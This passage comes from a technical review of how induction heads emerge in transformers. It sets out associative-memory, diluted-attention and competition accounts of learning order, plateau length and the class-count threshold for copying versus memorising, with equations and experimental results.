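
**Second-layer keys.** Once the output matrix works, the right logit rises when the second layer attends more to the position that holds the answer. The gradient therefore strengthens the match between the query and any token that makes up more of that position's key than of other keys. The first layer still attends evenly, so each key is an average of the tokens so far. If the trigger is at position 10 of a 20-token sequence and the answer at position 11, the trigger makes up 9.1% of the key at position 11 but only 4.1% of the average key. This difference is enough for the gradient step to store the pair "trigger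 as query, trigger in the buffer".

Even then, predictions are often near chance. Every position from the trigger onwards has a trace of the trigger in its key, so the query attends to all these positions, and the network tends to predict the trigger itself.

The gradient step on the first-layer keys comes once the query matches the trigger in the buffers and the output matrix can decode what the query retrieves. More attention from position t to position t − 1 then helps whenever the trigger is at t − 1 and the answer is at t, so the step strengthens that link in proportion to how often this happens.

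The scores after each step are below, without constants and small corrections. Here $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are the previous-token, matching and read-out strengths.

| Matrix | Pair it stores | Score after one step of size λ |
|---|---|---|
| Output matrix | retrieved token and the same token as prediction | $s_3\approx\lambda/(VT)$ |
| Second-layer keys | trigger as query and trigger in the buffer | $s_2\approx\lambda\,s_3/(VT^2)$ |
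| First-layer keys | position t and position t − 1 | $s_1(t)\approx\lambda\,s_2s_3\,P(t-1)/(Tt)$ |

Here $P(t-1)$ is the probability that the trigger first occurs at position t − 1. Each score is a product that includes the strengths learned before it, so the order of learning matters for the same reason as in the nested-logit formula. Reddy arrived at these products from the shape of the loss, and Bietti and colleagues from the gradients of the matrices.

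### Which assumptions carry the proof

Near-zero initialization makes attention and predictions uniform, so the gradients reduce to averages that can be computed by hand. Frozen random embeddings keep the vectors nearly orthogonal, so each score can be read separately. The matrices are trained in stages, each after the ones it depends on are finished. The proof also uses only the first layer's output for the second layer's keys, and it replaces the second layer's softmax with a linear approximation in the last step.

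The proof requires the vocabulary size V to be large compared with the sequence length T. In the step on the second-layer keys, the signal is of order 1/T and the error bound is of order T/V, so a clear signal is guaranteed only if V is well above T². Bietti and colleagues call the bound crude and expect that a finer analysis would improve it. Their experiments, with 65 characters and 256 positions, are far outside the range the proof covers but still agree with it, which suggests that the mechanism can form under weaker conditions than the proof assumes.

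The theorem explains the order of learning better than the length of the plateau. It accounts for a plateau, since two of the three memories can form while accuracy stays near chance, but it allows each step to be as large as necessary. For 1,000 tokens and sequences of length 20, the first step needs a size of about 20,000 to bring read-out strength to 1. Matching strength then needs a step of about 400,000, and the previous-token link in the middle of the sequence needs one of about 4,000. In their experiments, Bietti and colleagues used step sizes of 0.2 and 1. A real run replaces each of the theorem's steps with many small ones, during which all the matrices change together, and the theorem does not give the number of small steps. Muşat and colleagues analyze training without separate stages, which removes this obstacle to calculating how long the head takes to form.

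### What the experiments found about order

Bietti and colleagues tracked each memory separately by measuring its recall, the share of the pairs it should store for which the right partner scores highest. They first trained a network without a feed-forward layer on the outputs of random triggers alone, and froze some of the matrices for the first 300 steps.

The output matrix learned the right pairs on its own, while attention was still spread evenly, although accuracy remained poor. The key matrices learned nothing until it had done so. The second-layer keys learned more easily with the first-layer keys frozen than the reverse, which fits the order in the theorem. Training both together seemed to work even better, possibly because each improves the other's signal. Training in stages makes the proof tractable, but it is probably not the fastest way to form a head.

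When all the matrices were trained at once on all the tokens, the network learned the bigram table quickly and the induction head more slowly. The output matrix also improved early, but this helped predictions only a little until the key matrices improved too. Later in training, the output matrix and the feed-forward layer began to compete, and recall fell slightly in both.

The induction head formed more slowly when sequences had fewer triggers, when the fixed triggers were rare characters, and when triggers were random instead of fixed. Bietti and colleagues suggest that fewer or rarer triggers give the output matrix fewer examples to learn from, while random triggers give the second-layer key matrix more pairs to store. The head therefore takes longer to form on the data that make it general. In the trained second-layer key matrix, the pairs for capital letters appeared weaker than those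 for lowercase letters, since capitals are rarer and so less often triggers.

The choice of output characters in training affected how well copying generalised. Some networks were trained on outputs drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary, and others on outputs that followed the bigram table. The networks trained on bigram outputs copied less accurately when tested on unlikely outputs, whereas those trained on even outputs did well on both kinds. A likely reason is that the bigram table already predicts many of the likelier outputs, which leaves less error for the head to correct, so repetition teaches copying most effectively when the repeated token is otherwise hard to predict.

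These results do not depend much on the network being simplified. Recall developed similarly when Bietti and colleagues also trained the embeddings, added a nonlinear feed-forward layer and normalised the activations. With four heads per layer, attention to the previous token came mostly from one first-layer head, while several second-layer heads shared the matching. Muşat and colleagues found the same kind of stored pairs in an attention-only transformer trained on an item-label task. Each of the transformer's matrices had a single diagonal of large entries linking each token or position to its partner.

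### Late positions and the choice of position code

According to the formula for the first-layer keys, the link from position t to position t − 1 gets stronger the more often a trigger first appears at t − 1, and weaker the larger t is. Triggers usually first appear early, so the model should barely learn to attend from late positions to the token before them. Bietti and colleagues did find that the model learned this much faster for positions below 64 than for later ones.

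*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025) traces the weakness to how the network represents position. With absolute encoding, every position has its own vector, so the network has to learn "17 attends to 16" and "18 attends to 17" as separate pairs. With relative encoding, one vector stands for "one token back" wherever the token is. Every position then contributes to the same pairs, and the three-step calculation gives a previous-token strength that does not depend on t.

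They trained both kinds of network on sequences of 256 tokens. The relative version stored over 90% of the pairs it should, while the absolute version failed on most positions beyond 128. In a further test they trained on 128 tokens and evaluated on 256:

| Position code | Attention to previous token, first 128 positions | All 256 positions | Accuracy, first 128 positions | All 256 positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
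| Absolute | 0.55 | 0.20 | 83% | 79% |
| Relative | 0.95 | 0.93 | 87% | 90% |

The absolute version's attention fell much more than its accuracy, probably because the head needs a good buffer only where a trigger first appears, which is seldom late in the sequence. With relative encoding, however, this network's key matrix pairs "one token back" with each token seen in training, so a new token does not activate the link. Absolute encoding still works for new tokens because its pairs involve only positions.

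### How a finished head combines copying with the table

Wang and Sato also calculate what a network predicts when the context and the memorised table disagree. They scale the three memories by three numbers, which play the parts of previous-token, matching and read-out strength. If the first two are large, the logit for token v after a token q is approximately

$$\log\pi(v\mid q)+s_3\,\frac{f(v)}{\sum_{v'}f(v')}$$

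where $\pi(v\mid q)$ is the probability in the bigram table and $f(v)$ is how many times v has followed q in the context. A token to which the table gives a probability of 0.1% has a table score of −6.9. If it has followed q every time in this context, it beats a token with a table probability of 50% once $s_3$ exceeds 6.2.

The second term depends on the proportion of times that v followed q, not the number. Once the head is fully formed, four consistent repetitions therefore make the term no larger than one does. In this account, repetition in the data affects how fast the head develops much more than how strongly the finished head copies.

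To test the formula, Wang and Sato trained a network on pairs of capitals and countries, then gave it prompts in which one capital appeared with two different wrong partners. The network chose the partner that appeared more often, and its preference switched when the two were about equally common. In some prompts it instead answered with a memorised partner that was neither of the two. This happened most when the two were equally common, as expected if each then gets only half of the read-out strength. But it also happened when one partner filled almost the whole context, which the formula does not predict as readily.

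### Training the first layer first

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, reverse the stages and train the first layer before the second. In their task, every sequence comes from a new, randomly drawn bigram table, which the network must estimate from the context. A hidden rule, the same for all sequences, determines which earlier position each token depends on. When each token depends on the one before it, the solution is an induction head that averages over the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token.

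Their result is consistent with the order that Bietti and colleagues found. Before training starts, the second layer already has a small positive match between each token and its own copy, and the output layer already reads tokens correctly, but the previous-token link is absent.

The gradient on the first layer measures statistical dependence between positions. For the position that a token really depends on, it is proportional to

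$$\sum_{s,s'}\frac{\pi(s'\mid s)^2\,\mu(s)}{\mu(s')}-1$$

averaged over the tables π, where $\mu(s)$ is how often token s occurs in the long run. This is a form of mutual information, which is zero if the two tokens are independent. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens in which half of the sequences repeat the current token 80% of the time and the other half switch 80% of the time. The gradient towards the previous token is then 0.36. It is zero towards the token two places back and 0.13 towards the token three places back, so the link to the previous token grows fastest. If the sequences repeat or switch only 60% of the time, the gradient towards the previous token drops to 0.04. Data in which neighbouring tokens hardly depend on each other therefore give the first layer little to learn from.

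Nichani and colleagues prove that training brings the loss close to its lowest possible value, and that the trained network also works on bigram tables unlike those it saw in training. This is a stronger result than the three-step theorem, which guarantees only that the right pairs have the highest scores. It holds in the opposite regime, where the sequence is much longer than the vocabulary, and it still requires training in stages and the head start in the second layer.

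*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) analyses a model closer to a standard transformer, with relative positions, softmax attention, a nonlinear feed-forward layer and normalisation. It proves that gradient descent learns an induction head, but the proof trains only the position codes and the attention layer, and assumes that the other parts are already close to optimal. *Selective Induction Heads* (2025) relaxes the fixed rule about which position matters. Its sequences interleave chains in which a token depends on the one a certain number of places back, and that number changes with the context. Transformers trained on these data learned to infer the right distance from the sequence and copy the corresponding token. The paper constructs a three-layer transformer that can do this and proves that its predictions approach the statistically best ones as sequences get longer, but how gradient descent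 finds such a circuit is still unexplained.

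## The diluted-attention account: how context length and repetition set the waiting time

The three-step theorem of Bietti and colleagues explains the order in which an induction head's memories form, but not how long they take to form. In the diluted-attention account, this waiting time depends on how thinly an untrained network spreads its attention. If a prediction depends on one token among T, that token starts with 1/T of the attention, which is only 0.2% for a sequence of 512. The rest goes to tokens that contribute only noise. The weights that read the retrieved information learn slowly from this weak signal, and no gradient pushes attention towards the right token until those weights have learned something.

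Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, used this idea to derive equations for the length of the plateau. They began with a task much simpler than copying.

### One relevant token among many

Each sequence contains T random vectors with d dimensions, and the model has to output $y^*=W^*x_T$, the last vector multiplied by a fixed matrix. It must learn the matrix and also learn to attend to the last position. The model is a single attention layer with one adjustable score $a_t$ per position:

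$$y=W\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{softmax}(a)_t\,x_t$$

Because the attention scores depend only on position, the layer cannot use the tokens' content to determine where to attend, as a transformer can. This simplification makes the model solvable.

Zucchet and colleagues study it under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent that takes infinitely small steps on the average loss over all possible data. If W starts at zero and all scores start equal, two numbers describe the whole model. One is w, which measures how far W has grown in the direction of W* and ends at √d. The other is Δ, the lead of the last token's score over the others. The last token's share of attention, A, and the loss are then

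$$A=\frac{1}{1+(T-1)e^{-\Delta}},\qquad \text{loss}=\frac12\left[\left(1-\frac{Aw}{\sqrt d}\right)^2+\frac{(1-A)^2\,w^2}{d\,(T-1)}\right]$$

The first term is the part of the right answer that is still missing, and the second is noise from the other tokens. Following the slope of this loss gives two coupled equations:

$$\dot w=\frac{A(\sqrt d-Aw)}{d}-\frac{(1-A)^2w}{d(T-1)},\qquad \dot\Delta=A(1-A)\left[\frac{w(\sqrt d-Aw)}{d}+\frac{(1-A)w^2}{d(T-1)}\right]$$

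At the start, w grows at a speed of 1/(√d T), which is 1/4,096 for d = 64 and T = 512. Δ does not change at first, because every term in its equation contains w. Once w is positive, Δ rises, which increases A and makes w grow faster. As in the two earlier accounts, the output weights start to change before attention does, but the speeds now depend explicitly on the sequence length.

Close to the starting point the equations simplify to

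$$\dot w\approx\frac{1+\Delta}{\sqrt d\,T},\qquad \dot\Delta\approx\frac{w}{\sqrt d\,T}$$

Both speeds contain the factor 1/(√d T), so doubling the sequence length doubles the time that everything takes, and so does quadrupling the dimension. Zucchet and colleagues define the escape from the plateau as the moment when the loss has dropped to (1 − ε) of its initial value. Solving the simplified equations gives

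$$t_\varepsilon\approx\frac{\sqrt d\,T}{2}\,\ln\!\left(\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T\right)$$

With d = 64, T = 512 and ε = 0.8, this is 2,048 × ln 3,277, or about 16,600 units of time. (The full derivation has 2ε inside the logarithm, which adds about a tenth.)

The formula gets the scaling right but overestimates the time. In simulations the plateau length followed the power law

$$1.51\;T^{0.99}\,B^{-0.99}\,d^{0.49}$$

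where B is the number of copies of the relevant token. For one copy and the same d and T, that comes to about 5,600, a third of the formula's value. The simplified equations do not hold for as long as the formula needs them to. By time 16,600 they put Δ at about 28, whereas in the full model a lead of 6.2 is already enough to give the last token half of the attention.

Keeping the exponential in the softmax gives a better estimate. While A is small it is roughly $e^{\Delta}/T$, and this factor appears in both equations, so dividing one by the other leaves dΔ/dw = w, or Δ = w²/2. The time until attention takes off is then

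$$\sqrt d\,T\int_0^\infty e^{-w^2/2}\,dw\approx 1.25\,\sqrt d\,T$$

or about 5,100 in the example. This estimate has no logarithm, which agrees with fitted exponents so close to 1 and ½.

The loss, attention and weights also stayed close to the theoretical curves in five runs of ordinary training, with random starting weights, batches of 32 sequences, and T and d both set to 256.

### Repetition within a context and across samples

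A name can recur within one document, and a famous name can appear in many documents. Zucchet and colleagues model these two kinds of repetition separately because they act on different parts of the network.

Burstiness is repetition within a context. If the relevant token appears B times, always at the same positions, its copies together start with B/T of the attention, so both w and Δ grow B times faster at first. T/B therefore replaces T in the waiting time. In the example, four copies make 512 tokens behave like 128, which lowers the waiting time from 16,600 to about 3,400 under the escape formula and from 5,600 to about 1,400 under the power law.

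Repetition across samples leaves the attention alone. With probability p, one special vector takes the place of the relevant token, so the model sees that vector in the relevant position again and again. W learns what to do with it sooner than with anything else. That is enough to start sharpening the attention, and the sharper attention then speeds up learning in all the other directions. The plateau length becomes proportional to

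$$\frac{\sqrt d\,T}{\sqrt{p^2d+(1-p)^2}}$$

For d = 64, replacing the token in a tenth of the sequences shortens the plateau by about 17%, and replacing it in half of them cuts the plateau to a quarter of its length. At p = 1 the dimension cancels out, since the model has only one vector to learn about. The plateau shortens even when the test data contain no repetition. The gain is temporary because the other vectors appear less often in training, so in the long run the model learns them more slowly than it would from varied data.

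In the item-label task, skewed class frequencies are a form of repetition across samples, because the common classes appear as the query in many samples. By this argument, skew should help the output weights start learning, whatever its effect on memorising.

### What survives in a transformer

Zucchet and colleagues then trained a standard transformer with two layers and four heads on a harder version of the task, in which the relevant token sat at a random position and carried a marker. The plateau and the sudden drop remained, but the plateau's length now scaled as $d^{1.29}\,T^{0.80}\,B^{-0.80}$. Doubling the sequence length made the plateau 74% longer instead of twice as long.

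How fast the waiting time grows with context length $T$ depends heavily on the optimiser. In a one-layer, one-head transformer, the wait grew as $T^{1.07}$ with plain stochastic gradient descent, close to the theory, and as $T^{0.57}$ with Adam, the usual choice for language models. Adam rescales each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a weak but consistent signal probably takes less time to learn. On the hardest versions of the task, Adam was almost 100 times faster. When the relevant token stayed in the same position throughout training, the exponent was only about 0.3. Changing the number of layers or heads barely affected the exponents.

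Longer sequences could be harder to learn for reasons other than attention, so the waiting time's slow growth with T does not by itself prove that attention is the bottleneck. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They trained four-layer transformers to predict cellular automata, rows of coloured cells in which each new cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. Longer rows meant longer plateaus, and with 512 cells per row no model made any progress in 10,000 steps. When they added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps at every length. Changing the number of rules or colours did not affect the plateau length.

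In a second task, each output was the parity of one or more input bits (whether their sum is odd or even). With 32 input bits, the network usually succeeded only if the output depended on one bit or on all of them, and cases in between were hardest. More relevant tokens should reduce dilution, but they didn't always make this task easier because knowing only some of the relevant bits gives no information about their parity. Repetition shortens the wait because each of the B copies of a token carries the same information and is useful alone.

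Baherwani and colleagues also studied Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published snapshots from throughout training. For a given prompt, they compared the first snapshot that completed it correctly with the one before. Copying the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later snapshot into the earlier one recovered most of the improvement. On a prompt that repeats a string, two of these heads had changed from nearly uniform attention to a previous-token pattern and a copying pattern, as one would expect from dilution. The controlled tasks are less direct evidence about induction heads because their correct patterns depend only on position, and the researchers note that content-dependent patterns may behave differently.

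### Copying in the associative recall task

To study copying itself, Zucchet and colleagues used an associative recall task. Each sequence contains N pairs of tokens, each a key followed by its value, and ends with a query that matches one of the keys. The network must answer with that key's value. Keys and values come from the same vocabulary and are paired afresh in every sequence, so memorising pairs doesn't help and the network has to copy.

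Four-layer transformers with four heads per layer learned the task in a single jump. The previous-token pattern, which appeared only in the third layer, and the matching pattern, only in the fourth, sharpened at the same time. The researchers measured the wait as the number of steps to reach 5% accuracy and found

$$0.55\times(\text{vocabulary size})^{0.79}\times N^{2.25}$$

Doubling the vocabulary size, which corresponds to d in the simpler task, makes the wait 1.7 times as long, while doubling the number of pairs makes it 4.8 times as long. The researchers suggest that vocabulary size matters less because the network's residual connections already carry most of what the output layer needs.

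In the recall task there is nothing to memorise, so a larger vocabulary can only slow the learning of copying. Chan and colleagues saw the opposite in the item-label task, where more classes pushed networks towards copying. More classes also slow memorising in that task, and this effect must be larger than the slowing of copying. Diluted attention can explain why context length and burstiness matter, but on its own it predicts the opposite of the observed effect of class count.

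Both kinds of repetition shortened the wait, as measured on test data without repetition. Repeating the query's key within the context made the jump come up to about four times as soon, and drawing the query more often from two favoured tokens made it come up to about twice as soon. One would expect repetition within the context to have the stronger effect when the wait depends so steeply on N.

More repetition always made the training loss fall sooner, but beyond a certain amount the networks failed on test sequences where the query's key appeared only once. They failed because a network could do well in training by answering with the most frequent value, without using the query. Each pair in a training sequence held the query's key with probability B/N, and the other keys appeared at most once. With 32 pairs and four copies on average, the query's key appears at least twice in about 92%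 of sequences, and in all of those its value is the most common one.

In some runs, test accuracy began to rise again late in training. A small share of the training sequences still had a single copy, and the frequency rule fails on these, so training on them still slightly favored proper copying.

The harm therefore occurs only when the answer alone repeats. Chan and colleagues avoided it with a decoy that appeared as often as the query's class, and in Reddy's task every class in the context appears B times. Data in which other classes repeat as often as the answer should keep most of the speed-up from burstiness, because a model can use the repetition only by matching the query.

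### Two diluted patterns and a quadratic wait

Muşat and colleagues use a model of the whole head to explain why the number of pairs has such a steep effect. In their version of the item-label task, items, labels and position codes are new random vectors in every sequence. The two members of a pair have related position codes, so the first layer can learn to link them, but no position has a fixed code that the network could learn to look for. The network has two attention layers with one head each and a linear output layer, and it is trained to minimize the squared error of its answer to the query. Each attention layer appends its output to the vector at each position instead of adding to it, which keeps the different kinds of information fully separate.

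Such a network has $28D^2$ weights for vectors of dimension D, or 7,168 for D = 16. But if training starts from zero and uses the average gradient over all data, only 19 independent numbers can change. Rotating all the items and labels in the same way, or all the position codes in a way that preserves their pairing, leaves the statistics of the data unchanged, so it must also leave the average gradient unchanged. Few matrices are unchanged by every such rotation, so half of the D × D blocks that make up the weights must stay at zero, and most of the others can only be multiples of the identity matrix. The blocks that compare position codes with each other can also contain a multiple of the matrix that links the two codes of a pair. In the first layer, that multiple is the previous-token strength.

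During training, three of the 19 strengths grew large: the previous-token strength $s_1$, the matching strength $s_2$ and the read-out strength $s_3$. When the researchers let only these three change, the induction head formed slightly sooner, so the other 16 had not been helping.

For the calculation of the waiting time, Muşat and colleagues assume that all vectors are at right angles and that the query always matches the last pair. If A is now the query's attention to the correct label, the loss can be written as

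$$\text{loss}=(1-s_3A)^2+\frac{s_3^2\,(1-A)^2}{2N-1},\qquad A=\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N-1},\qquad y=s_2\,\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+2N-2}$$

Apart from a factor of ½, this is the loss of the one-layer model, with $s_3$ in place of w/√d and 2N in place of T. The two models differ in y, the lead in score that sharpens the query's attention. In the one-layer model, gradient descent can adjust y directly. Here, y is the matching strength multiplied by a share of first-layer attention that starts at only about 1/(2N).

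Training goes through two stages. In the first, both attention layers are still uniform, and the output layer learns to repeat the average of everything in the context, because the right label is in there. Its strength follows

$$\dot s_3\approx\frac{1-s_3}{N}$$

and reaches ½ after about 0.69N units of time. This barely helps. The loss falls from 1 to 1 − 1/(2N), which for 32 pairs is a drop of 1.6%.

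The second stage is much slower. The gradient on matching strength passes through both uniform layers and picks up a factor of 1/(2N) from each, so that

$$\dot s_2\approx\frac{s_3\,e^{s_1}}{2N^2},\qquad \dot s_1\approx s_2\,\dot s_2$$

The previous-token strength is therefore about $s_2^2/2$ and trails behind until $s_2$ has grown. Muşat and colleagues prove that the strengths pass ½ in the order read-out, matching, previous-token, at times that grow in proportion to N, N² and N². Solving the approximate equations for long contexts gives the following times:

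| Strength | Time to reach ½ | 32 pairs | 64 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-out | 0.69 N | 22 | 44 |
| Matching | 0.96 N² + N | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Previous-token | 1.7 N² + N | 1,800 | 7,100 |

The head does not yet work when all three strengths have reached ½. With 32 pairs, the query's attention to the right label has by then risen only from 1.56% to 1.60%. By the same approximation, the loss falls sharply somewhat later, at around 2.5N², so the time to a working head also grows quadratically. In experiments the waiting times followed the quadratic curve, but these runs trained only the three strengths and used the same idealised data as the proof, so they test the calculation more than its relevance to a full transformer.

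Squared error also removes a condition of the nested-logit account, in which the loss initially has a slope with respect to the read-out strength only if some labels are missing from the context. Under squared error, the network starts by predicting zero, and predicting the average of the context is always an improvement, so the first stage happens regardless of the number of labels.

### Why the exponents differ

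The estimates of how the wait grows with context length range from well below linear to steeper than quadratic:

| Source | Model and training | Attention patterns to learn | Growth of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zucchet and colleagues | Single attention layer, gradient flow | 1 | $T^{0.99}$ |
| Zucchet and colleagues | One-layer transformer, plain gradient descent | 1 | $T^{1.07}$ |
| Zucchet and colleagues | One-layer transformer, Adam | 1 | $T^{0.57}$ |
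| Muşat and colleagues | Three strengths, gradient flow | 2 | $N^2$ |
| Zucchet and colleagues | Four-layer transformer on recall, Adam | 2 | $N^{2.25}$ |

Whether the waiting time grows linearly or quadratically with context length depends mostly on how many layers with uniform attention the signal must pass through, because each one divides the signal by the context length. The matching score in the associative-memory account contains 1/T² for the same reason. If the first layer already attended to the previous token, the waiting time in the model of Muşat and colleagues would grow in proportion to N. This fits Olsson and colleagues' finding that models began to benefit from context earlier when the architecture supplied the shifted key directly.

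The loss function also changes the exponent. Under squared error, read-out strength settles near 1 and stays there during the second stage. In the nested-logit formula, which uses cross-entropy, read-out strength keeps growing, roughly as t/(2N) when there are many more labels than pairs. Matching strength then grows as t²/(8N³), so the wait should lengthen as $N^{1.5}$. Language models train with cross-entropy, so the quadratic law may be too steep for them.

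That makes the measured 2.25 harder to explain. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that each of the two attention layers adds its own exponent. But for a single pattern under Adam, they found exponents between 0.57 and 0.80 when the relevant token's position varied, so two layers would add up to at most 1.6. Part of the excess may come from how they measured the wait. With fewer than 20 pairs, a network that guesses among the values in its context already passes 5% accuracy, and it can learn to do that long before it has an induction head. This would make short contexts look easier than they are and the fitted curve steeper.

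In other models, the waiting time grows more slowly with context length N. It is proportional to N in the competition account, and *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) derives a wait proportional to N/log N for transformers that train on only one prediction per sequence. Its simulations agree, though the paper notes that more elaborate optimisers and position codes introduce effects outside the theory. The logarithm appears because the average of 1/n over positions 1 to N is roughly (log N)/N. Tokens near the start have few others to attend to, so their attention is less diluted and they may supply much of the early signal. Muşat and colleagues exclude this effect by always placing the matching pair last, where dilution is greatest.

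The predictions about burstiness also differ. Muşat and colleagues conjecture that repetition shortens the effective context. If B copies replaced the context length N with N/B in a quadratic law, four copies would make the head form 16 times sooner. But they prove in their 2026 paper that, for contexts much longer than B, repetition only multiplies the gradient by B. Four copies then make the head form four times sooner, and doubling both the context length and the number of copies still doubles the wait.

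## The competition account: how the number of classes decides whether the head forms

The competition account explains why more classes push networks towards copying, which diluted attention cannot. A network that memorises its classes quickly has little error left from which to learn copying. With more classes, memorising takes longer, so the error lasts longer, leaving more time to learn copying. Reddy had described this competition in words. Alex Nguyen and Reddy then put it into equations in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, a preprint from late 2024. They used the equations to calculate the class-count threshold K*, above which training ends in copying and below which it ends in memorisation.

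Their model is a one-layer transformer without a full induction head. Each context token holds both an item and its label, so a query that matches an earlier copy of its item can read the label from the same token, and no earlier layer has to record which item came before which label. The model has a matching strength and a read-out strength but no previous-token strength. The theory therefore covers only match-and-copy attention, the second half of an induction head.

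### The one-layer network and its threshold

Each sequence contains N = 100 item-label pairs, drawn at random from a fixed set of K. Each item is a random vector of 63 numbers that is the same every time it appears, and its label is +1 or −1. The query is always one of the 100 items in the context, so the model can bring the loss to zero either by memorising the labels or by copying them from the context. The attention layer adds its output to the query's vector, and a three-layer neural network with 512 units per hidden layer predicts the label from the sum.

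This network memorised the labels and never learned to copy when there were far fewer than about 10,000 classes, and it copied without memorising when there were far more. Close to 10,000, the random starting weights determined which of the two a run learned. Copying also appeared abruptly after a plateau, as it does in deeper networks. The one-layer model therefore reproduces most of what the theory has to explain, with far fewer parts than a deeper network.

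To make it solvable, Nguyen and Reddy add two assumptions. One is that the memorising and copying parts are separate and that their scores simply add up. The classifier sees only the query's item and produces a score $z_{\text{mem}}$. The attention layer sees only the context and produces a score $z_{\text{copy}}$. The probability of the label +1 is then

$$\sigma(z_{\text{mem}}+z_{\text{copy}}),\qquad z_{\text{copy}}=s_3\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{e^{\,s_2\,x_j\cdot x_q}}{\sum_k e^{\,s_2\,x_k\cdot x_q}}\;\ell_j$$

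where σ is the logistic function, $x_q$ is the query's item, and $x_j$ and $\ell_j$ are the items and labels in the context. The other assumption is already visible in this formula: out of all the weights in the attention layer, only the matching strength $s_2$ and the read-out strength $s_3$ matter for learning to copy.

Neither assumption follows from the network's equations. In the real one-layer transformer, the attention output passes through the classifier, so the two parts could interfere. Nguyen and Reddy chose the assumptions because the query's item contains everything needed for memorising and the attention output contains everything needed for copying. They checked the resulting predictions mostly on the original transformer, not the simplified model. Other researchers have since found evidence that the two circuits share parts in larger networks.

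### How leftover error drives copying

If the network gives the correct label probability p, raising that label's score by a small amount lowers the cross-entropy loss by 1 − p times that amount. The gradient that reaches the attention layer is therefore proportional to the probability the network still gives to the wrong label. If the classifier has memorised a class and already gives its label 99%, a sequence with that class as the query barely changes the attention layer.

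Let u be this leftover error, averaged over all K classes and with the classifier working alone. It starts at ½, because an untrained network guesses between two labels, and it falls to zero if the classifier memorises everything. As long as copying is weak, the two strengths follow

$$\dot s_3=\frac{u}{N}\left(e^{s_2}-c\,s_3\right),\qquad \dot s_2=\frac{u}{N}\,s_3\,e^{s_2}$$

where c is another average over the classifier's scores and rises from ½ towards 1 during memorisation. The factor 1/N comes from diluted attention, since an untrained layer gives the right item only one hundredth of its attention.

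The equation for read-out strength has a nonzero starting speed, u/N, because the network can learn something useful even at zero matching strength. At that point the attention layer retrieves the average of all the labels in the context, which is slightly informative because it includes the query's own label. With 100 random labels, a split of 55 to 45 is typical, and since the query is one of the 100 items, its label is the majority label 55% of the time. The network can therefore lower its loss a little by favouring the majority, which increases read-out strength. Once read-out strength is positive, matching strength grows too, because retrieving the right label now lowers the loss. The term with c slows the growth of read-out strength a little, because the majority label is often wrong and relying on it too heavily reduces accuracy.

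Both equations contain the same factor u. A network learns copying at half its initial speed once the classifier has cut the leftover error to a quarter, and at a tenth of its initial speed once the error has fallen to 5%. If u reaches zero before copying has formed, both strengths stop where they are. The classifier affects the attention layer only by removing the error that the attention layer would have learned from.

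During the plateau, copying has almost no effect on memorisation, although memorisation does affect copying. The copying part of the loss is of order 1/N, so while copying is weak, the classifier memorises as fast as it would without an attention layer. Once copying has formed, it slows memorisation sharply.

### How long copying takes

Nguyen and Reddy solve the equations approximately by dropping the term with c, which is small at first. If read-out strength starts at zero and matching strength at $b_0$, the two then stay linked in the same way as in the one-layer diluted-attention model:

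$$s_2=b_0+\tfrac12 s_3^2$$

Putting this into the equation for read-out strength and integrating until the strengths run away gives the condition for copying to form:

$$2\int_0^{t}u\,dt'=N\sqrt{2\pi}\;e^{-b_0}$$

The left side is a clock that runs at full speed while the classifier is guessing and slows down as it memorises. The right side is the time that the clock has to reach. If there are so many classes that the classifier makes no progress, u stays at ½, the clock shows ordinary time, and copying forms at $N\sqrt{2\pi}\,e^{-b_0}$. For N = 100 this gives:

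| Initial matching strength $b_0$ | Time until copying forms |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 413 |
| 0 | 251 |
| 0.5 | 152 |

The unit of time is arbitrary because the theory determines the number of training steps only up to a constant. Dropping the term with c changes the time only slightly. For $b_0$ = 0, numerically integrating the full equations with c held at ½ gives a time about a tenth longer.

The waiting time grows in proportion to N, as in the diluted-attention model, but here it also depends exponentially on the initial matching strength $b_0$, because a slightly larger initial match makes all later growth faster. If $b_0$ is strongly negative, the dependence is steeper, and the time grows roughly as $N e^{-2b_0}$.

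### How long memorising takes

The clock's final value, $2\int_0^\infty u\,dt'$, measures how long the classifier takes to memorise K classes. Copying forms only if this value exceeds $N\sqrt{2\pi}\,e^{-b_0}$. The number of classes enters the theory only through this integral.

No existing theory predicts how the leftover error of a three-layer network falls with time and the number of classes, $K$, so Nguyen and Reddy measured it. They trained the classifier by itself on between 500 and 50,000 classes and added up its error over training. The total was finite at every class count and grew as $K^{0.7}$, so a hundred times as many classes take about 25 times as long to memorise. Because this time grows more slowly than $K$, the classifier requires fewer presentations per class when there are more classes.

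Setting the two times equal gives the threshold:

$$K^{*}\propto\left(N\,e^{-b_0}\right)^{1/0.7}=N^{1.43}\,e^{-1.43\,b_0}$$

Doubling the context length doubles the time needed to learn copying, so the number of classes must grow by a factor of about 2.7 for the classifier to take twice as long to learn. The threshold also depends strongly on the initial matching strength, $b_0$. If the threshold is 10,000 classes when $b_0$ = 0, it is about 4,900 when $b_0$ = 0.5 and about 20,400 when $b_0$ = −0.5.

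The exponent 1.43 applies to the one-layer model. A full induction head needs two attention patterns to form, and under some assumptions the time this takes grows as N². If memorising time still grew as $K^{0.7}$, the threshold would grow as $N^{2.9}$, and doubling the context length would raise it about sevenfold. Both exponents also depend on the classifier, since 0.7 was measured on one architecture with one kind of data.

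The formula also covers skewed class frequencies. With a Zipfian exponent of 1 and 10,000 classes, the 100 most common classes account for only 53% of the queries. A network that has memorised those classes still makes errors on almost half of its training data, so the leftover error falls slowly and the total keeps growing. According to Nguyen and Reddy, the total has no upper bound for exponents of 1 or less, because the rare classes that the network has not memorised dominate its loss. In that case, copying always forms eventually.

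### Slow memorising or too little room

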